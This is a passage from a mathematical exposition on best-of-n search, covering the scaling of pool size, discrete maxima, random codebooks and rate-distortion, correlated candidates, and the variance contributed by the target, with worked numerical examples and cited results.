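For overlaps, integrating the exact density near r gives the corresponding pool size:

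n ≈ r sqrt(2πd(1 − r²)) · (1 − r²)^(−d/2)

Suppose a searcher wants an overlap of 0.5 in 50 dimensions. The exponent alone gives about 1,300 candidates. The prefactor raises this nearly eightfold, to about 10,000, and the exact density gives 10,700. In 1,000 dimensions, the exponent alone gives about 3 × 10^62 candidates, compared with the 10^64 found earlier from the exact density.

The same error looks smaller when we fix the pool size and estimate the best score. With 10,000 candidates in 50 dimensions, the exponential formula predicts a best overlap of 0.56, but the typical value is 0.50. The gap of 0.06 is still about 1.5 times the standard deviation between trials.

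These pool sizes give one successful candidate on average. Tripling the pool raises the chance of at least one success to about 95 percent. For an overlap of 0.5 in 50 dimensions, the tripled pool has about 32,000 candidates.

Polyak and Shcherbakov (2016), in *Why does Monte Carlo Fail to Work Properly in High-Dimensional Optimization Problems?*, calculate the exact size of such a pool. They draw points uniformly from a ball and look for the maximum of a linear function, chosen as one of the easiest optimisation problems. In ten dimensions, coming within 5 percent of the maximum with 95 percent probability takes about 8.9 million points. An estimate based on the exponent alone, for the same probability, gives only about 340,000. So even a ten-dimensional search can need a very large pool if the required score is close to the maximum, and the exponent alone can greatly underestimate its size.

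### Checking the binary formula

We can check the entropy formula against exact binomial probabilities for d = 100 and n = 1,000,000. Here log2(n)/d is about 0.199, so H(p) = 0.801 and p = 0.757. The formula predicts a best agreement of about 75.7 coordinates out of 100.

The exact calculation gives a lower figure:

| Agreements out of 100 | Expected number of candidates with at least this many | Chance that the best has exactly this many |
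|---|---|---|
| 72 | 6.3 | 9% |
| 73 | 2.3 | 34% |
| 74 | 0.83 | 32% |
| 75 | 0.28 | 16% |
| 76 | 0.09 | 6% |

The typical winner agrees in 73 or 74 places, about two fewer than the entropy formula predicts. The prefactor accounts for nearly all of the difference.

The number of agreements is an integer, so the derivation uses a sum instead of an integral. When S counts agreements, this changes 1/λ* to 1/(1 − exp(−λ*)), where exp(−λ*) = (1 − p)/p. The exponent alone gives an expected 6.1 candidates with at least 74 agreements. Including the prefactor for discrete scores lowers this to 0.85, close to the exact value of 0.83.

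Györfi and colleagues approximate the tail probability more accurately by combining the rate function with the normal curve. Their formula is Φ(−sqrt(2d I(p − c/d))), where Φ is the standard normal cumulative probability. For fair coin flips, the constant c lies between 0.5 and 0.534, so the formula lowers the threshold by about half an agreement before applying the rate function. At 74 agreements, it gives an expected count of 0.834, which matches the exact value to three digits.

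### Why discrete scores have no smooth limit

For a continuous score, the random variation in the best score approaches a Gumbel distribution as the pool grows. The number of agreements, however, must be a whole number. Near the top of the pool, each extra agreement multiplies the expected number of candidates by about (1 − p)/p, which is 0.35 at 74 agreements. This ratio does not approach 1 as d grows with alpha fixed, so the steps between possible scores remain about as large as the random variation.

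When the score is a count of agreements, the winner's distribution depends on where the typical maximum falls between two whole numbers, and that position keeps changing as the pool grows. With a million candidates in 100 dimensions, 73 and 74 agreements are almost equally likely. With two million, 74 is the most likely result, at 38 percent, compared with 26 percent for 75. With three million, 74 and 75 are almost equally likely. Because this pattern keeps repeating, the winner's score has no single limiting distribution, even after shifting and rescaling.

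The same problem arises for other discrete variables. *Rates of convergence for extremes of geometric random variables* (2015) names the geometric and Poisson distributions as standard examples whose maxima have no useful limiting distribution. *Oscillations for order statistics of some discrete processes* (2020) describes Poisson maxima as clustering on two values with high probability, because the Poisson tail falls faster than geometrically. Negative binomial variables have a geometric tail, so their maxima spread over many integers. Agreement counts in the exponential regime behave like geometric variables near the maximum, since the ratio between the probabilities of neighbouring counts approaches a constant.

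The best score can again have a Gumbel limit if the dimension grows fast enough. *Stein's Method for Multivariate Extremes* (2013) gives such a limit for binomial variables whose number of trials increases with the sample size. When ln n is small compared with d, the winner's agreement fraction is close to one half and (1 − p)/p is close to 1. The best score then varies over many whole numbers, so the gaps between them no longer matter.

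### Random codebooks

Claude Shannon used an exponentially large random pool to study lossy compression, which saves space by allowing some error. In his scheme, the sender and receiver share a list of random vectors, called a codebook. To transmit a vector t, the sender searches the list for a close match and sends its position. The receiver looks up that entry and uses it in place of t.

In best-of-n terms, t is the hidden target and the codebook entries are the candidates. Specifying one of the n entries takes ln n nats, or log2(n) bits, so the coding rate is alpha = (ln n)/d nats per coordinate.

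A searcher fixes n and estimates how good the best match will be, while a code designer fixes the permitted error and estimates how large n must be. Shannon's rate-distortion function R(D) is the smallest rate at which an average error of D per coordinate is possible. *Source Coding, Large Deviations, and Approximate Pattern Matching* (Dembo and Kontoyiannis, 2018) derives the codebook's performance from large deviations. For a given t, the position of the first acceptable match has a geometric distribution with mean 1/p, where p is the probability that a random entry is close enough.

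The plus-or-minus-one case corresponds to compressing coin flips. With a codebook of a million entries, the sender can describe 100 flips using about 20 bits, and the receiver typically gets 73 or 74 right. If the sender instead sent the first 20 flips and the receiver guessed the rest, the receiver would get 60 right on average.

For coordinates with variance σ² and squared error, the Gaussian rate-distortion function is

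R(D) = (1/2) ln(σ²/D)

*Refined Asymptotics for Rate-Distortion using Gaussian Codebooks for Arbitrary Sources* (2017) starts from this rate for both Gaussian and spherical codebooks. Solving alpha = R(D) gives D = σ² exp(−2 alpha).

The sphere formula gives the same result. A candidate with overlap r comes closest to the target if its length is r|t|, which leaves a squared distance of |t|²(1 − r²). Substituting the best overlap, r² = 1 − exp(−2 alpha), gives |t|² exp(−2 alpha). Since |t|² is about dσ², the error per coordinate is σ² exp(−2 alpha).

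The best candidates for matching by distance are therefore shorter than the target. Their coordinates should have variance σ² − D instead of σ². If σ² = 1 and the permitted error D is 0.5, candidates with variance 0.5 need alpha = 0.347. For candidates with variance 1, Dembo and Kontoyiannis's formula for a mismatched Gaussian codebook gives alpha = 0.387. In 100 dimensions, this difference multiplies the required pool by about 54. If the pool stays at alpha = 0.347, using the longer candidates raises the error from 0.50 to 0.55.

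This mismatch has affected practical compression methods. Several early lossy versions of the Lempel-Ziv algorithm searched a database with the same distribution as the data. Dembo and Kontoyiannis say this is roughly why those versions compressed suboptimally. In a Gaussian example with σ² = 2 and D = 1, they also find that underestimating the data's variance when building the codebook worsens compression more than overestimating it.

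Dembo and Kontoyiannis show that a codebook designed for Gaussian data achieves the same rate on other stationary ergodic data with mean zero and the same variance σ². Gaussian candidates favour no direction, so only the target's length affects how hard it is to match. For long strings of data, the squared length per coordinate is close to σ², but it still varies enough to make some targets easier to match than others.

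## Allowing for candidates that resemble one another

The forecasts so far assume independent candidates. In practice, a searcher may vary one promising design a thousand times, draw several candidates from each of a few starting points, or assemble every candidate from the same few parts. The scores then tend to be positively correlated. A random target also makes scores dependent, but here the target is fixed, so all the dependence comes from the candidates.

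Scores are again in units of one candidate's standard deviation. M_n is the largest of n independent standard normal variables. For 1,000 candidates, it has mean 3.24 and standard deviation 0.35.

### One component shared by every candidate

Suppose each candidate combines a random vector c, common to the whole pool, with a variation z_i of its own:

x_i = sqrt(ρ) c + sqrt(1 − ρ) z_i

Taking the inner product with the target and dividing by the target's length gives the score

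S_i = sqrt(ρ) Z_0 + sqrt(1 − ρ) Z_i

where Z_0, Z_1, ..., Z_n are independent standard normal variables. Each score has variance 1, and any two scores have correlation ρ. The common factor Z_0 adds the same amount to every score, so it never changes which candidate wins. It can therefore be taken outside the maximum:

max S_i = sqrt(ρ) Z_0 + sqrt(1 − ρ) M_n

*On the Maximum of Dependent Gaussian Random Variables* (Lopes, 2018) uses this decomposition to study unusually low maxima. The decomposition also gives the mean and variance of the maximum. The common factor has mean 0, so the selection gain is sqrt(1 − ρ) times the gain from independent candidates. The variance is ρ + (1 − ρ) Var(M_n). The second term shrinks as the pool grows, but the variance never falls below ρ.

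With 1,000 candidates and ρ = 0.5, the expected best score drops from 3.24 to 2.29, while its standard deviation rises from 0.35 to 0.75. Doubling the pool adds 0.14 to the expected best score, less than a fifth of the standard deviation. If one searcher draws 1,000 candidates and another draws 2,000, each with a separate common factor, the larger search finds the better candidate about 55 percent of the time, compared with two thirds for independent candidates.

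To leading order, the expected best score is sqrt(1 − ρ) sqrt(2 ln n), which equals sqrt(2 ln n^(1−ρ)). By this formula, n correlated candidates have the same expected best score as n^(1−ρ) independent ones. Matching the expected best scores without the leading-order approximation gives a more accurate effective number of independent candidates. The table gives both numbers for 1,000 candidates.

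| Correlation ρ | Expected best score | Standard deviation | Effective number | n^(1−ρ) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.24 | 0.35 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| 0.1 | 3.08 | 0.46 | about 570 | 501 |
| 0.25 | 2.81 | 0.59 | about 240 | 178 |
| 0.5 | 2.29 | 0.75 | about 56 | 32 |
| 0.75 | 1.62 | 0.88 | about 12 | 5.6 |
| 0.9 | 1.03 | 0.96 | about 4 | 2.0 |

The power law underestimates the effective number of candidates because it leaves out the logarithmic correction to sqrt(2 ln n), which is larger for small pools. Even the more accurate effective number matches only the mean of the best score. The best of 56 independent candidates has a standard deviation of about 0.46, compared with 0.75 for the best of the correlated candidates.

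Poor results also become much more common. At ρ = 0.5, the best of 1,000 scores less than half its expected value in about 6 percent of trials, compared with fewer than one in 10^23 for independent candidates. Lopes shows that the chance of falling below a fraction δ of sqrt(2(1 − ρ) ln n) shrinks roughly like n to the power −(1 − ρ)(1 − δ)²/ρ. When ρ and δ are both 0.5, this exponent is −1/4, so halving the risk takes about 16 times as many candidates.

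All of this applies to trials that each draw a new c. Once a searcher has fixed c, for example by choosing the design to vary, the scores are independent again, with a known mean of sqrt(ρ) Z_0 and a smaller standard deviation of sqrt(1 − ρ).

### When the correlations differ from pair to pair

Real pools rarely have the same correlation between every pair, but comparison inequalities can still bound the best score. The best known is Slepian's lemma. Take two sets of jointly Gaussian scores with mean 0 and variance 1, and suppose that every pair in the second set is at least as correlated as the matching pair in the first. Then for every level z,

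P(best of first set ≤ z) ≤ P(best of second set ≤ z)

The inequality holds because raising the correlation between two scores makes it more likely that both are below z, which raises the chance that no score in the pool exceeds z.

If all the correlations in a pool lie between 0.2 and 0.5, the lemma implies that the pool's expected best score lies between those of two equal-correlation models, one with correlation 0.2 and the other with 0.5. For 1,000 candidates, that range is 2.29 to 2.90.

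The lemma applies at every z, so it also covers exceptionally good results. A common factor makes these less likely because the lower mean outweighs the extra variance. The best of 1,000 candidates exceeds 4 in 3.1 percent of trials when the candidates are independent, compared with 1.2 percent at ρ = 0.5.

Slepian's lemma requires matching variances. The Sudakov-Fernique inequality does not, though it compares only expected values. As Duchemin, in *Slepian and Gordon Theorems with application*, states it, if

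E(X_i − X_j)² ≤ E(Y_i − Y_j)²

for every pair of scores, then the expected maximum of the X's is at most that of the Y's. A common factor cancels from every difference, so the inequality ignores it, as the expected gain does. If the mean squared difference between any two candidates' scores is at least 2v, the expected best is at least sqrt(v) E(M_n), however unequal the variances are.

Negatively correlated candidates could in principle produce a higher expected best score than independent ones. With two candidates, a searcher can draw x and also test −x, which raises the expected best score from 0.56 to 0.80. But many candidates cannot all be strongly negatively correlated with one another. The variance of their total score cannot be negative, so the average correlation between pairs is at least −1/(n − 1).

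Mulgund (2026) proved in *Stochastic Domination of Gaussian Maxima* that, for any correlation matrix, the expected maximum score is at most sqrt(n/(n − 1)) times its value for independent scores. It reaches this limit only when every pair of scores has correlation −1/(n − 1). The largest possible improvement is 41 percent for two candidates, 5 percent for ten and 0.05 percent for 1,000. Making candidates' scores negatively correlated is therefore worthwhile only in very small pools.

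Slepian's lemma could not settle this, because an arbitrary correlation matrix may have some entries above −1/(n − 1) and others below it. Mulgund instead compares whole distributions, and shows that if the scores can be written as a common factor with variance 1/n plus an independent remainder, their maximum is no more likely than the maximum of independent scores to exceed any given level. This holds even if some pairs are negatively correlated. The result also settles the Weak Simplex Conjecture, a problem about designing signals for a noisy channel that goes back to an observation by Shannon.

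### How much correlation a large pool can tolerate

A correlation that is negligible in a small pool can matter in a large one. In the equal-correlation model, the common factor has standard deviation sqrt(ρ) and the Gumbel fluctuation has width about 1/sqrt(2 ln n), so the ratio of their squares is about 2ρ ln n. The correlation also lowers the centre by about (ρ/2) sqrt(2 ln n), or ρ ln n Gumbel widths. Both effects vanish relative to the Gumbel width only if ρ ln n goes to zero.

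The same threshold appears when candidates form a sequence and resemble their neighbours most, as when each one modifies the last. Let r_k be the correlation between scores k steps apart, and assume it is the same everywhere in the sequence. Berman (1964), in *Limit Theorems for the Maximum Term in Stationary Sequences*, proved that the maximum has the same Gumbel limit as for independent scores, with the same centre and scale, if

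r_n ln n → 0

Leadbetter, Lindgren and Rootzén note in *Conditions for the Convergence in Distribution of Maxima of Stationary Normal Processes* that Berman gave an alternative condition, which requires the squares of the correlations to have a finite sum.

Berman's condition concerns the correlation between distant candidates, so even a correlation of 0.9 between neighbours does not violate it. If one candidate scores z, a neighbour with correlation r scores about rz on average, with standard deviation sqrt(1 − r²). For the neighbour to reach z as well, its score must exceed that average by z sqrt((1 − r)/(1 + r)) standard deviations. This gap grows with z, so very high scores stop clustering in the limit.

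The convergence is slow. If r = 0.9 and a candidate scores at the typical maximum for 1,000 candidates, its neighbour has about a 24 percent chance of scoring at least as high. For a million candidates, the chance is still about 14 percent. Berman's condition does not guarantee that the independent formula is reliable for a searcher who modifies one design step by step.

If the correlations decay more slowly, the limit itself changes. Mittal and Ylvisaker (1975), in *Limit distributions for the maxima of stationary Gaussian processes*, studied sequences in which r_n falls smoothly to zero but r_n ln n grows without bound. They proved that

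(max S_i − sqrt(1 − r_n) b_n) / sqrt(r_n)

approaches a standard normal distribution, where b_n is the usual centre for independent scores. These are the constants of the equal-correlation model with ρ = r_n. The slowly fading correlations act like a common factor, whose normal variation hides the narrower Gumbel fluctuation.

At the boundary, where r_n ln n approaches a constant γ, both sources of variation remain. The form of the limit can be seen in the equal-correlation model, where the best score, measured in Gumbel widths from the independent centre, is a Gumbel variable, minus γ, plus sqrt(2γ) times an independent standard normal variable. Ji and Peng (2023), in *On the Maxima of Suprema of Dependent Gaussian Models*, find the same three types of limit for the longest of many queues with a shared stream of arrivals. The limit is Gumbel, normal or a mixture, depending on the relative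 size of the shared part.

In a single pool, the common factor causes half the variance of the best score when the correlation between candidates is about 0.11 for 1,000 candidates, or about 0.06 for a million. At 0.11, the expected best score is only 6 percent below its value for independent candidates. Forecasts that assume independence are therefore noticeably wrong about the spread at lower correlations than they are about the mean.

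*The maximum of a strongly correlated Gaussian process* (Li and Muirhead, 2026) extends the normal limit to less regular correlations and to scores spread over space. The proof uses the best linear prediction of the highest score, which weights each candidate's score by its probability of being the highest. When all candidates are equally likely to score highest, this prediction is the expected highest score plus the pool's average score. With 1,000 candidates, the pool average accounts for 89 percent of the variance of the highest score when ρ = 0.5, and less than 1 percent when the candidates are independent.

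A searcher who needs only the leading term can tolerate much more dependence. In *Fundamental Limits of Exact Support Recovery in High Dimensions*, Gao and Stoev (2018) give the exact condition under which the ratio of the maximum to sqrt(2 ln m) approaches 1 in every growing subset of m candidates from the pool. For any positive correlation level, the number of others that a candidate can be correlated with above that level must stay bounded as the pool grows. How fast the correlations fade does not matter. But the result covers only the limiting ratio, so it cannot be used to predict the random variation or the gain from doubling the pool.

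### Families with a common ancestor

Suppose the pool consists of k families, each descended from a separate random ancestor. Two members of the same family have correlation ρ, and members of different families are independent. An ancestor's contribution still cannot affect which member of its family is best, but it now helps determine which family contains the best candidate.

The expected-count argument from the exponential regime shows how many families are needed. The maximum is most likely to be reached when the family part and the individual part are both high, with the family part sqrt(ρ) sqrt(2 ln n) of its own standard deviations above its mean. A family that good probably exists if the number of families, k, is at least about n^ρ. To leading order, resemblance within families then does not lower the maximum.

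For 1,000 candidates with ρ = 0.5, n^ρ is about 32. A single family has an expected best score of 2.29. Ten families of 100 give about 3.0, and 100 families of ten give about 3.2, close to the 3.24 expected from independent candidates. Using ten ancestors instead of one therefore recovers about 70 percent of the loss without adding candidates. It also reduces the standard deviation of the best score from 0.75 to about 0.46, because the result no longer depends on a single ancestor.

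When the structure is less simple, one can find a lower bound on the maximum by keeping only a subset of weakly correlated candidates. The maximum over the whole pool is at least as high as the maximum over the subset, which Slepian's lemma bounds from below. Lopes points out a trade-off, since a stricter limit on correlation leaves fewer candidates in the subset.

Suppose 1,000 candidates form a sequence in which those k steps apart have correlation 0.9^k. Keeping every tenth one leaves 100 candidates with correlations of at most 0.35, so the expected best is at least 2.02. Keeping every twentieth raises this bound to 2.11, but keeping every fortieth lowers it to 1.95.

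Candidates can also belong to overlapping groups. Suppose each candidate combines two of N ingredients, and two candidates have correlation r if they share an ingredient and 0 otherwise. Here r cannot exceed 1/2. *Maximum of sparsely equicorrelated Gaussian fields and applications* (Heiny, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) proves that the best of all N(N − 1)/2 pairs has the same Gumbel limit as if the pairs were independent, provided that 1 − 2r is much larger than ln ln N/sqrt(ln N). Any fixed r below 1/2 meets this condition once N is large enough, whereas earlier proofs did not go beyond r = 1/3.

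For N = 1,000, the right-hand side of the theorem's condition is 0.74, so the theorem gives little information about a pool of that size. The most extreme case, r = 1/2, is more informative. Each score can then be the sum of two independent ingredient scores divided by sqrt(2), so the winner combines the two best ingredients. Its expected score is about 4.37, against 4.73 for 499,500 independent candidates. This 8 percent loss is much smaller than the 29 percent loss when every pair of candidates has a correlation of 1/2, because most pairs here have no ingredient in common.

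### Variation in only a few directions

Candidates that vary in only a few directions do not necessarily have correlated scores. If they are independent Gaussian draws with covariance matrix Σ, then for a fixed target their scores are independent too, each with variance

t'Σt = sum over all i and j of t_i Σ_ij t_j

The selection gain is still E(M_n) times the square root of this variance, so confining variation to a few directions reduces the gain only if it leaves less variance in the direction of the target. Suppose candidates have variance 1 in ten of 1,000 coordinates and none in the others, while the target has equal entries in all 1,000. Then t'Σt is 1 percent of |t|², and the gain is a tenth of what it would be with variance 1 in every coordinate. The effective number of candidates is still n, but each one varies less in the direction of the target.

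The effective number does fall when a searcher draws a few random ingredients once and builds the whole pool from them. With k ingredients, let g be the list of their k scores, which are independent standard normal variables. A candidate that mixes the ingredients with weights u_i, scaled so that their squares add up to 1, scores

S_i = u_i·g ≤ |g|

The best possible mixture points along g and scores |g|, so no pool of mixtures can exceed that score, however large. This cap averages less than sqrt(k). With four ingredients the average is 1.88, less than the expected best of 21 independent candidates, and with ten it is 3.08, less than the expected best of 1,000. A pool of 1,000 random mixtures of ten ingredients has an expected best of only about 2.6, because the mixture closest to g has an overlap of about 0.84 with it.

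Ingredients often differ in strength. If their scores have variances λ_1, ..., λ_k, with λ_1 the largest, the expected best score satisfies

E(max S_i) ≤ sqrt(λ_1 + ... + λ_k) = sqrt(λ_1 r)

where r = (λ_1 + ... + λ_k)/λ_1 is the effective rank. If each ingredient has half the variance of the one before, r stays below 2 however many ingredients there are. Even an unlimited pool built from 100 such ingredients has an expected best of at most 1.41 times the standard deviation of the strongest one.

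A related measure, the stable rank, can mislead when used as a count of candidates. In *A Sharp Lower-tail Bound for Gaussian Maxima with Application to Bootstrap Methods*, Lopes and Yao (2018) define the stable rank of a covariance matrix as the square of the sum of its diagonal entries, divided by the sum of the squares of all its entries. They use it to guarantee that a pool contains a large, weakly correlated subset, which gives a lower bound on the best score but not an upper bound.

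For 1,000 candidates with equal correlation 0.5, the stable rank is 4, but the expected best score is 2.29, compared with 1.03 for four independent candidates. The stable rank is low because a factor shared by all the candidates accounts for half the variance, even though it doesn't affect which one is chosen. Subtracting the pool average from every score raises the stable rank to 999. Anyone using stable rank to judge a pool's variety should therefore subtract the average first.

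### Estimating the correlation from a pilot sample

A single pool, however large, is not enough to estimate ρ, because its members share one value of Z_0 and the effect of that value cannot be distinguished from a higher or lower mean. A pilot study therefore needs several batches, each with a new draw of whatever its members share, such as a new ancestor.

With B batches of m candidates, the calculation has four steps:

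1. Compute the variance of the scores inside each batch and average these variances. Call the result W. It estimates the variance of the individual parts.
2. Compute the variance of the B batch averages and subtract W/m, the part due to averaging only m individuals. Call the result C, and set it to zero if it is negative. It estimates the variance of the shared part.
3. Estimate the correlation as ρ = C/(C + W).
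4. For a new pool of n candidates with a new shared part, forecast a best score of (overall average) + sqrt(W) E(M_n), with standard deviation sqrt(C + W Var(M_n)).

Suppose a pilot of 20 batches of ten has an overall average of 50 points, an average within-batch variance of 36, and a variance of 39.6 between the batch averages. Then C = 39.6 − 3.6 = 36, and ρ = 0.5. For a pool of 1,000, the forecast is 50 + 6 × 3.24, or about 69.4 points, with a standard deviation of about 6.4.

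If the searcher treated all 200 pilot scores as independent, they would calculate a standard deviation of about 8.5 for the scores. The forecast would then be about 77.5 points, with a standard deviation of 3.0. It would be eight points too high, and its stated uncertainty would be less than half the true value.

The expected gain depends only on W, and random error in this pilot's estimate of W changes the forecast gain of 19.4 points by about one point. The estimate of C is much less certain because it rests on only 20 batch averages. Changing it by one standard error in either direction gives a ρ between about 0.4 and 0.6. For a fixed number of pilot candidates, using more batches with fewer members improves the estimate of C but makes the estimate of W somewhat less precise.

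If the full search will reuse an ancestor from the pilot, that ancestor's contribution is no longer random. The forecast should then start from the average of that ancestor's batch instead of the overall average, and replace C with W/m, the remaining uncertainty about the batch average. In the example, this lowers the standard deviation from 6.4 points to about 2.8.

The procedure assumes that correlations are roughly equal within a batch and that individual scores are close to normal far into the upper tail. If the full pool will contain several families, step 4 applies to each family separately, and the overall winner is the best of the family winners. If the correlations are unequal but the variances are similar, repeating the forecast with the lowest and highest plausible ρ, with C + W fixed, gives a range for the expected best score.

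## Finding where the remaining fluctuation comes from

The forecasts so far assume a fixed target, with only the candidates varying between trials. In many searches the target varies too. An encoder, for example, receives a new block of data each time, and some blocks are harder to match than others. All the candidates in one trial are scored against the same target, so their scores can rise and fall together even when the candidates are independent.

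### Conditioning on the target

Let p(t) be the probability that a random candidate scores above some level when the target is t. Two independent candidates both score above that level with probability p(t)², and averaging over random targets gives E[p(t)²]. This is at least (E[p(t)])², the value for independent scores, and the two are equal only if p(t) is the same for almost every target. Scores are therefore independent only if a candidate's score has the same distribution for almost every target.

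To handle the dependence, fix the target, apply the theory for independent scores, and then average over targets. If F_t(s) is the probability that one candidate scores at most s against the target t, then

P(best score ≤ s) = E[F_t(s)^n]

*Fixed-length lossy compression in the finite blocklength regime* (Kostina and Verdú, 2011) proves this formula for random codebooks, where t is the data and the candidates are the codewords. The formula is exact for any pool size and any distribution of targets.

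Averaging over targets before taking the nth power gives (E[F_t(s)])^n, which is never larger than E[F_t(s)^n] and so overstates the best score. Suppose a searcher combines scores from many trials in 100 dimensions, each with a new Gaussian target, and applies the quantile rule to them. Longer targets spread the scores more widely, so the combined distribution has a heavier tail than a normal one. The rule then puts the typical best of a million at about 4.97 standard deviations instead of 4.75. This error of about 0.22 is almost as large as the standard deviation of the best score against a fixed target, 0.25.

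Conditioning also splits the variance:

Var(best) = E[Var(best | t)] + Var(E[best | t])

The first term, the candidate part, is the variation that remains when we keep the same target and draw a new pool. The second, the target part, arises because some targets are easier to match than others.

### How three common scores depend on the target

Let the target t, like each candidate x, have d independent standard normal coordinates. Given t, the score x·t has mean 0 and standard deviation |t|. The mean is the same for every target, so two candidates' scores are uncorrelated, but they share the factor |t|. When the target is unusually long, both scores tend to be large in absolute value, though their signs may differ. The squares of the two scores have a correlation of 1/(d + 3).

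The shared part is easier to see in squared distance. Given t, the mean of |x − t|² is d + |t|², so a target far from the origin is far from nearly every candidate. Two candidates' squared distances have covariance Var(|t|²) = 2d. Each coordinate of x − t has variance 2, so a single squared distance has variance 8d. The correlation is therefore 2d/8d = 1/4 in every dimension, which is also the target's share of the variance when the pool has only one candidate.

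For vectors of plus and minus ones, the target part is zero if the candidates' signs are fair coin flips. Each sign then agrees with the target's with probability one half, whatever the target is, so the number of agreements has the same binomial distribution for every target and the scores are independent. The earlier distribution of the best score among a million candidates in 100 dimensions, with 73 or 74 agreements most likely, therefore applies unchanged to random targets. If the candidates' coins favour +1, targets with many +1s are easier to match, and the scores become dependent.

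For the same reason, independent, uniformly random directions have independent overlaps with any random unit vector drawn separately from them, as Zhang shows. So with Gaussian candidates, all the dependence between their inner products with the target comes from the target's length.

### When the target's length matters more than luck

Divide the inner product by sqrt(d), so that one score has variance 1, and write L = |t|/sqrt(d). Then

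best score = L · M_n

where M_n is the largest of n independent standard normal variables and does not depend on L. Since E[L²] = 1, the variance splits exactly into

Var(best) = Var(M_n) + Var(L) · (E M_n)²

The first term is about π²/(12 ln n), the variance of the Gumbel fluctuation. For the second, L² has variance 2/d, so L has variance of about 1/(2d), and (E M_n)² is about 2 ln n. The total is

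Var(best) ≈ π²/(12 ln n) + (ln n)/d

The candidate part shrinks as the pool grows, while the target part increases. They are equal when

ln n = (π/sqrt(12)) · sqrt(d) ≈ 0.907 sqrt(d)

The total variance is also lowest at this point. Enlarging the pool beyond it still improves the average result but makes individual results less predictable.

A Gumbel fluctuation of G has the same effect as multiplying the number of candidates by e^G, and G has a standard deviation of 1.28. Reaching a score s requires ln n of about s²/(2L²), so a change of one standard deviation in L changes the required ln n by about sqrt(2) ln n/sqrt(d). At the crossover, this change is also 1.28, so a value of L one standard deviation below its mean has the same effect as a value of G one standard deviation below its mean. Either is equivalent to losing nearly three quarters of the pool.

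The table gives the standard deviations for 100 dimensions, calculated from the exact variance of L and accurate moments of M_n.

| Candidates | From the candidates | From the target | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.43 | 0.18 | 0.46 |
| 1,000 | 0.35 | 0.23 | 0.42 |
| 10,000 | 0.30 | 0.27 | 0.41 |
| 100,000 | 0.27 | 0.31 | 0.41 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.25 | 0.34 | 0.42 |
| 1,000,000,000 | 0.20 | 0.43 | 0.48 |

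The best of a billion candidates is slightly less predictable than the best of a hundred. The two parts become equal at about 30,000 candidates. The crossover formula gives only 8,700, mainly because 2 ln n overestimates (E M_n)². In 1,000 dimensions, the formula gives a crossover at about three trillion candidates, so for inner products the target part matters mainly in tens or hundreds of dimensions.

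Zhang derives the limiting distributions for a closely related case, where the candidates are random directions and the target is Gaussian. After centring and scaling, the square of the largest absolute score has a Gumbel limit if (ln n)²/d goes to zero and a normal limit if that ratio grows without bound. If the ratio approaches a positive constant c, the limit is a standard normal variable plus an independent Gumbel variable divided by sqrt(2c). These two terms have equal variance when c = π²/12, which is the same crossover. If the dimension stays fixed while the pool grows, some candidate eventually points almost exactly along the target, so the best score approaches |t| and only the target's variation remains.

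The same threshold appears in number partitioning, a problem in combinatorial optimisation where d random weights are divided into two groups. Each division is a vector of plus and minus ones, and the list of weights acts as the shared target. The "energy" of a division is the absolute difference between the two groups' sums, divided by sqrt(d). In *Proof of the local REM conjecture for number partitioning II*, Borgs, Chayes and colleagues prove that energies near level a behave like independent draws if a is much smaller than d^(1/4), but not if a grows in proportion to d^(1/4). The best of n scores is about sqrt(2 ln n), so it reaches order d^(1/4) when ln n is of order sqrt(d).

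For Gaussian weights, their theorem also shows that dependence between the energies raises the expected number of pairs of divisions with energies near a by a factor of about exp(a⁴/(2d)). The random length L of the target explains this factor. The number of divisions with energies near a varies with L roughly like exp(a²(L² − 1)/2). Since L² has variance 2/d, the mean square of this number exceeds its squared mean by the same factor.

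Borgs and colleagues find that high-energy divisions also begin to resemble one another. At a = κ d^(1/4), the overlap between two typical divisions, multiplied by sqrt(d), is centred on κ² or −κ² instead of 0. This happens because both divisions have a component of size a along the weight vector, which contributes a²/d or −a²/d to their overlap.

### Exponentially large pools

When n = exp(alpha d), the pool is far beyond the crossover. The best inner product per dimension, x·t/d, is about L sqrt(2 alpha), and its two standard deviations are

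- from the candidates: about 1.28/(d sqrt(2 alpha))
- from the target: about sqrt(alpha/d)

The first is of order 1/d because the Gumbel fluctuation of the total score stays bounded as d grows. The second is of order 1/sqrt(d) because L² is an average over d random coordinates.

With alpha = 0.5 and 100 dimensions, the candidates contribute about 0.013 to the relative fluctuation in the winner's score, and the target contributes about 0.071. For any single target, the expected number of candidates above a given score still falls sharply near the winner's typical score, but that typical score varies by about 7 percent between random targets.

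Other scores that are sums over coordinates follow the same pattern. For a given target, Cramér's theorem gives the limit of the winner's score per dimension, which depends on averages over the target's coordinates. These averages vary by order 1/sqrt(d) from target to target, unless every target is equally difficult, as with fair plus-or-minus-one candidates.

### A worked example with squared distance

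Suppose |t|² = r d, and let delta be the squared distance per dimension between the target and the best candidate. To find delta, tilt the candidates' distribution towards the target by multiplying its density by exp(−λ|x − t|²), and write u = 1 + 2λ. The tilted candidates have an average squared distance of 1/u + r/u² per dimension. Setting this equal to delta gives

delta u² − u − r = 0

The rate function, which equals alpha for the winner, is

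I = (1/2) ln u + (r/2)(1 − 1/u) − (delta/2)(u − 1)

For r = 1 and delta = 1, the positive solution is u = 1.618, the golden ratio, and alpha is 0.123. Dembo and Kontoyiannis's closed-form rate for Gaussian codebooks has the same value. In 100 dimensions, this rate corresponds to a pool of about 210,000 candidates.

Now let the target's length vary while the pool size stays fixed. Raising r by a small amount e increases the rate function by e(1 − 1/u)/2, and raising delta by h lowers it by h(u − 1)/2. These changes cancel when h = e/u, so the best distance moves by 1/u times the change in r, or 0.618 times when u = 1.618.

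A longer target increases the distance to all candidates, but it also makes those distances vary more, so the best candidate can be closer than average by a larger margin. This partly offsets the greater typical distance.

In 100 dimensions, r has a standard deviation of sqrt(2/100) = 0.141, so the target contributes 0.618 × 0.141 = 0.087 to the standard deviation of delta. The candidates contribute 1.28/(λd) ≈ 0.042, where λ = (u − 1)/2 = 0.309.

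We can check these limits with a saddlepoint calculation, which approximates the whole tail probability instead of just its exponent. The table gives both sets of results for 210,000 candidates in 100 dimensions.

| Squared distance per dimension | Large-dimension formula | Saddlepoint calculation |
|---|---|---|
| Average for the best candidate | 1.00 | 1.06 |
| Standard deviation from the target | 0.087 | 0.091 |
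| Standard deviation from the candidates | 0.042 | 0.044 |
| Total standard deviation | 0.097 | 0.101 |

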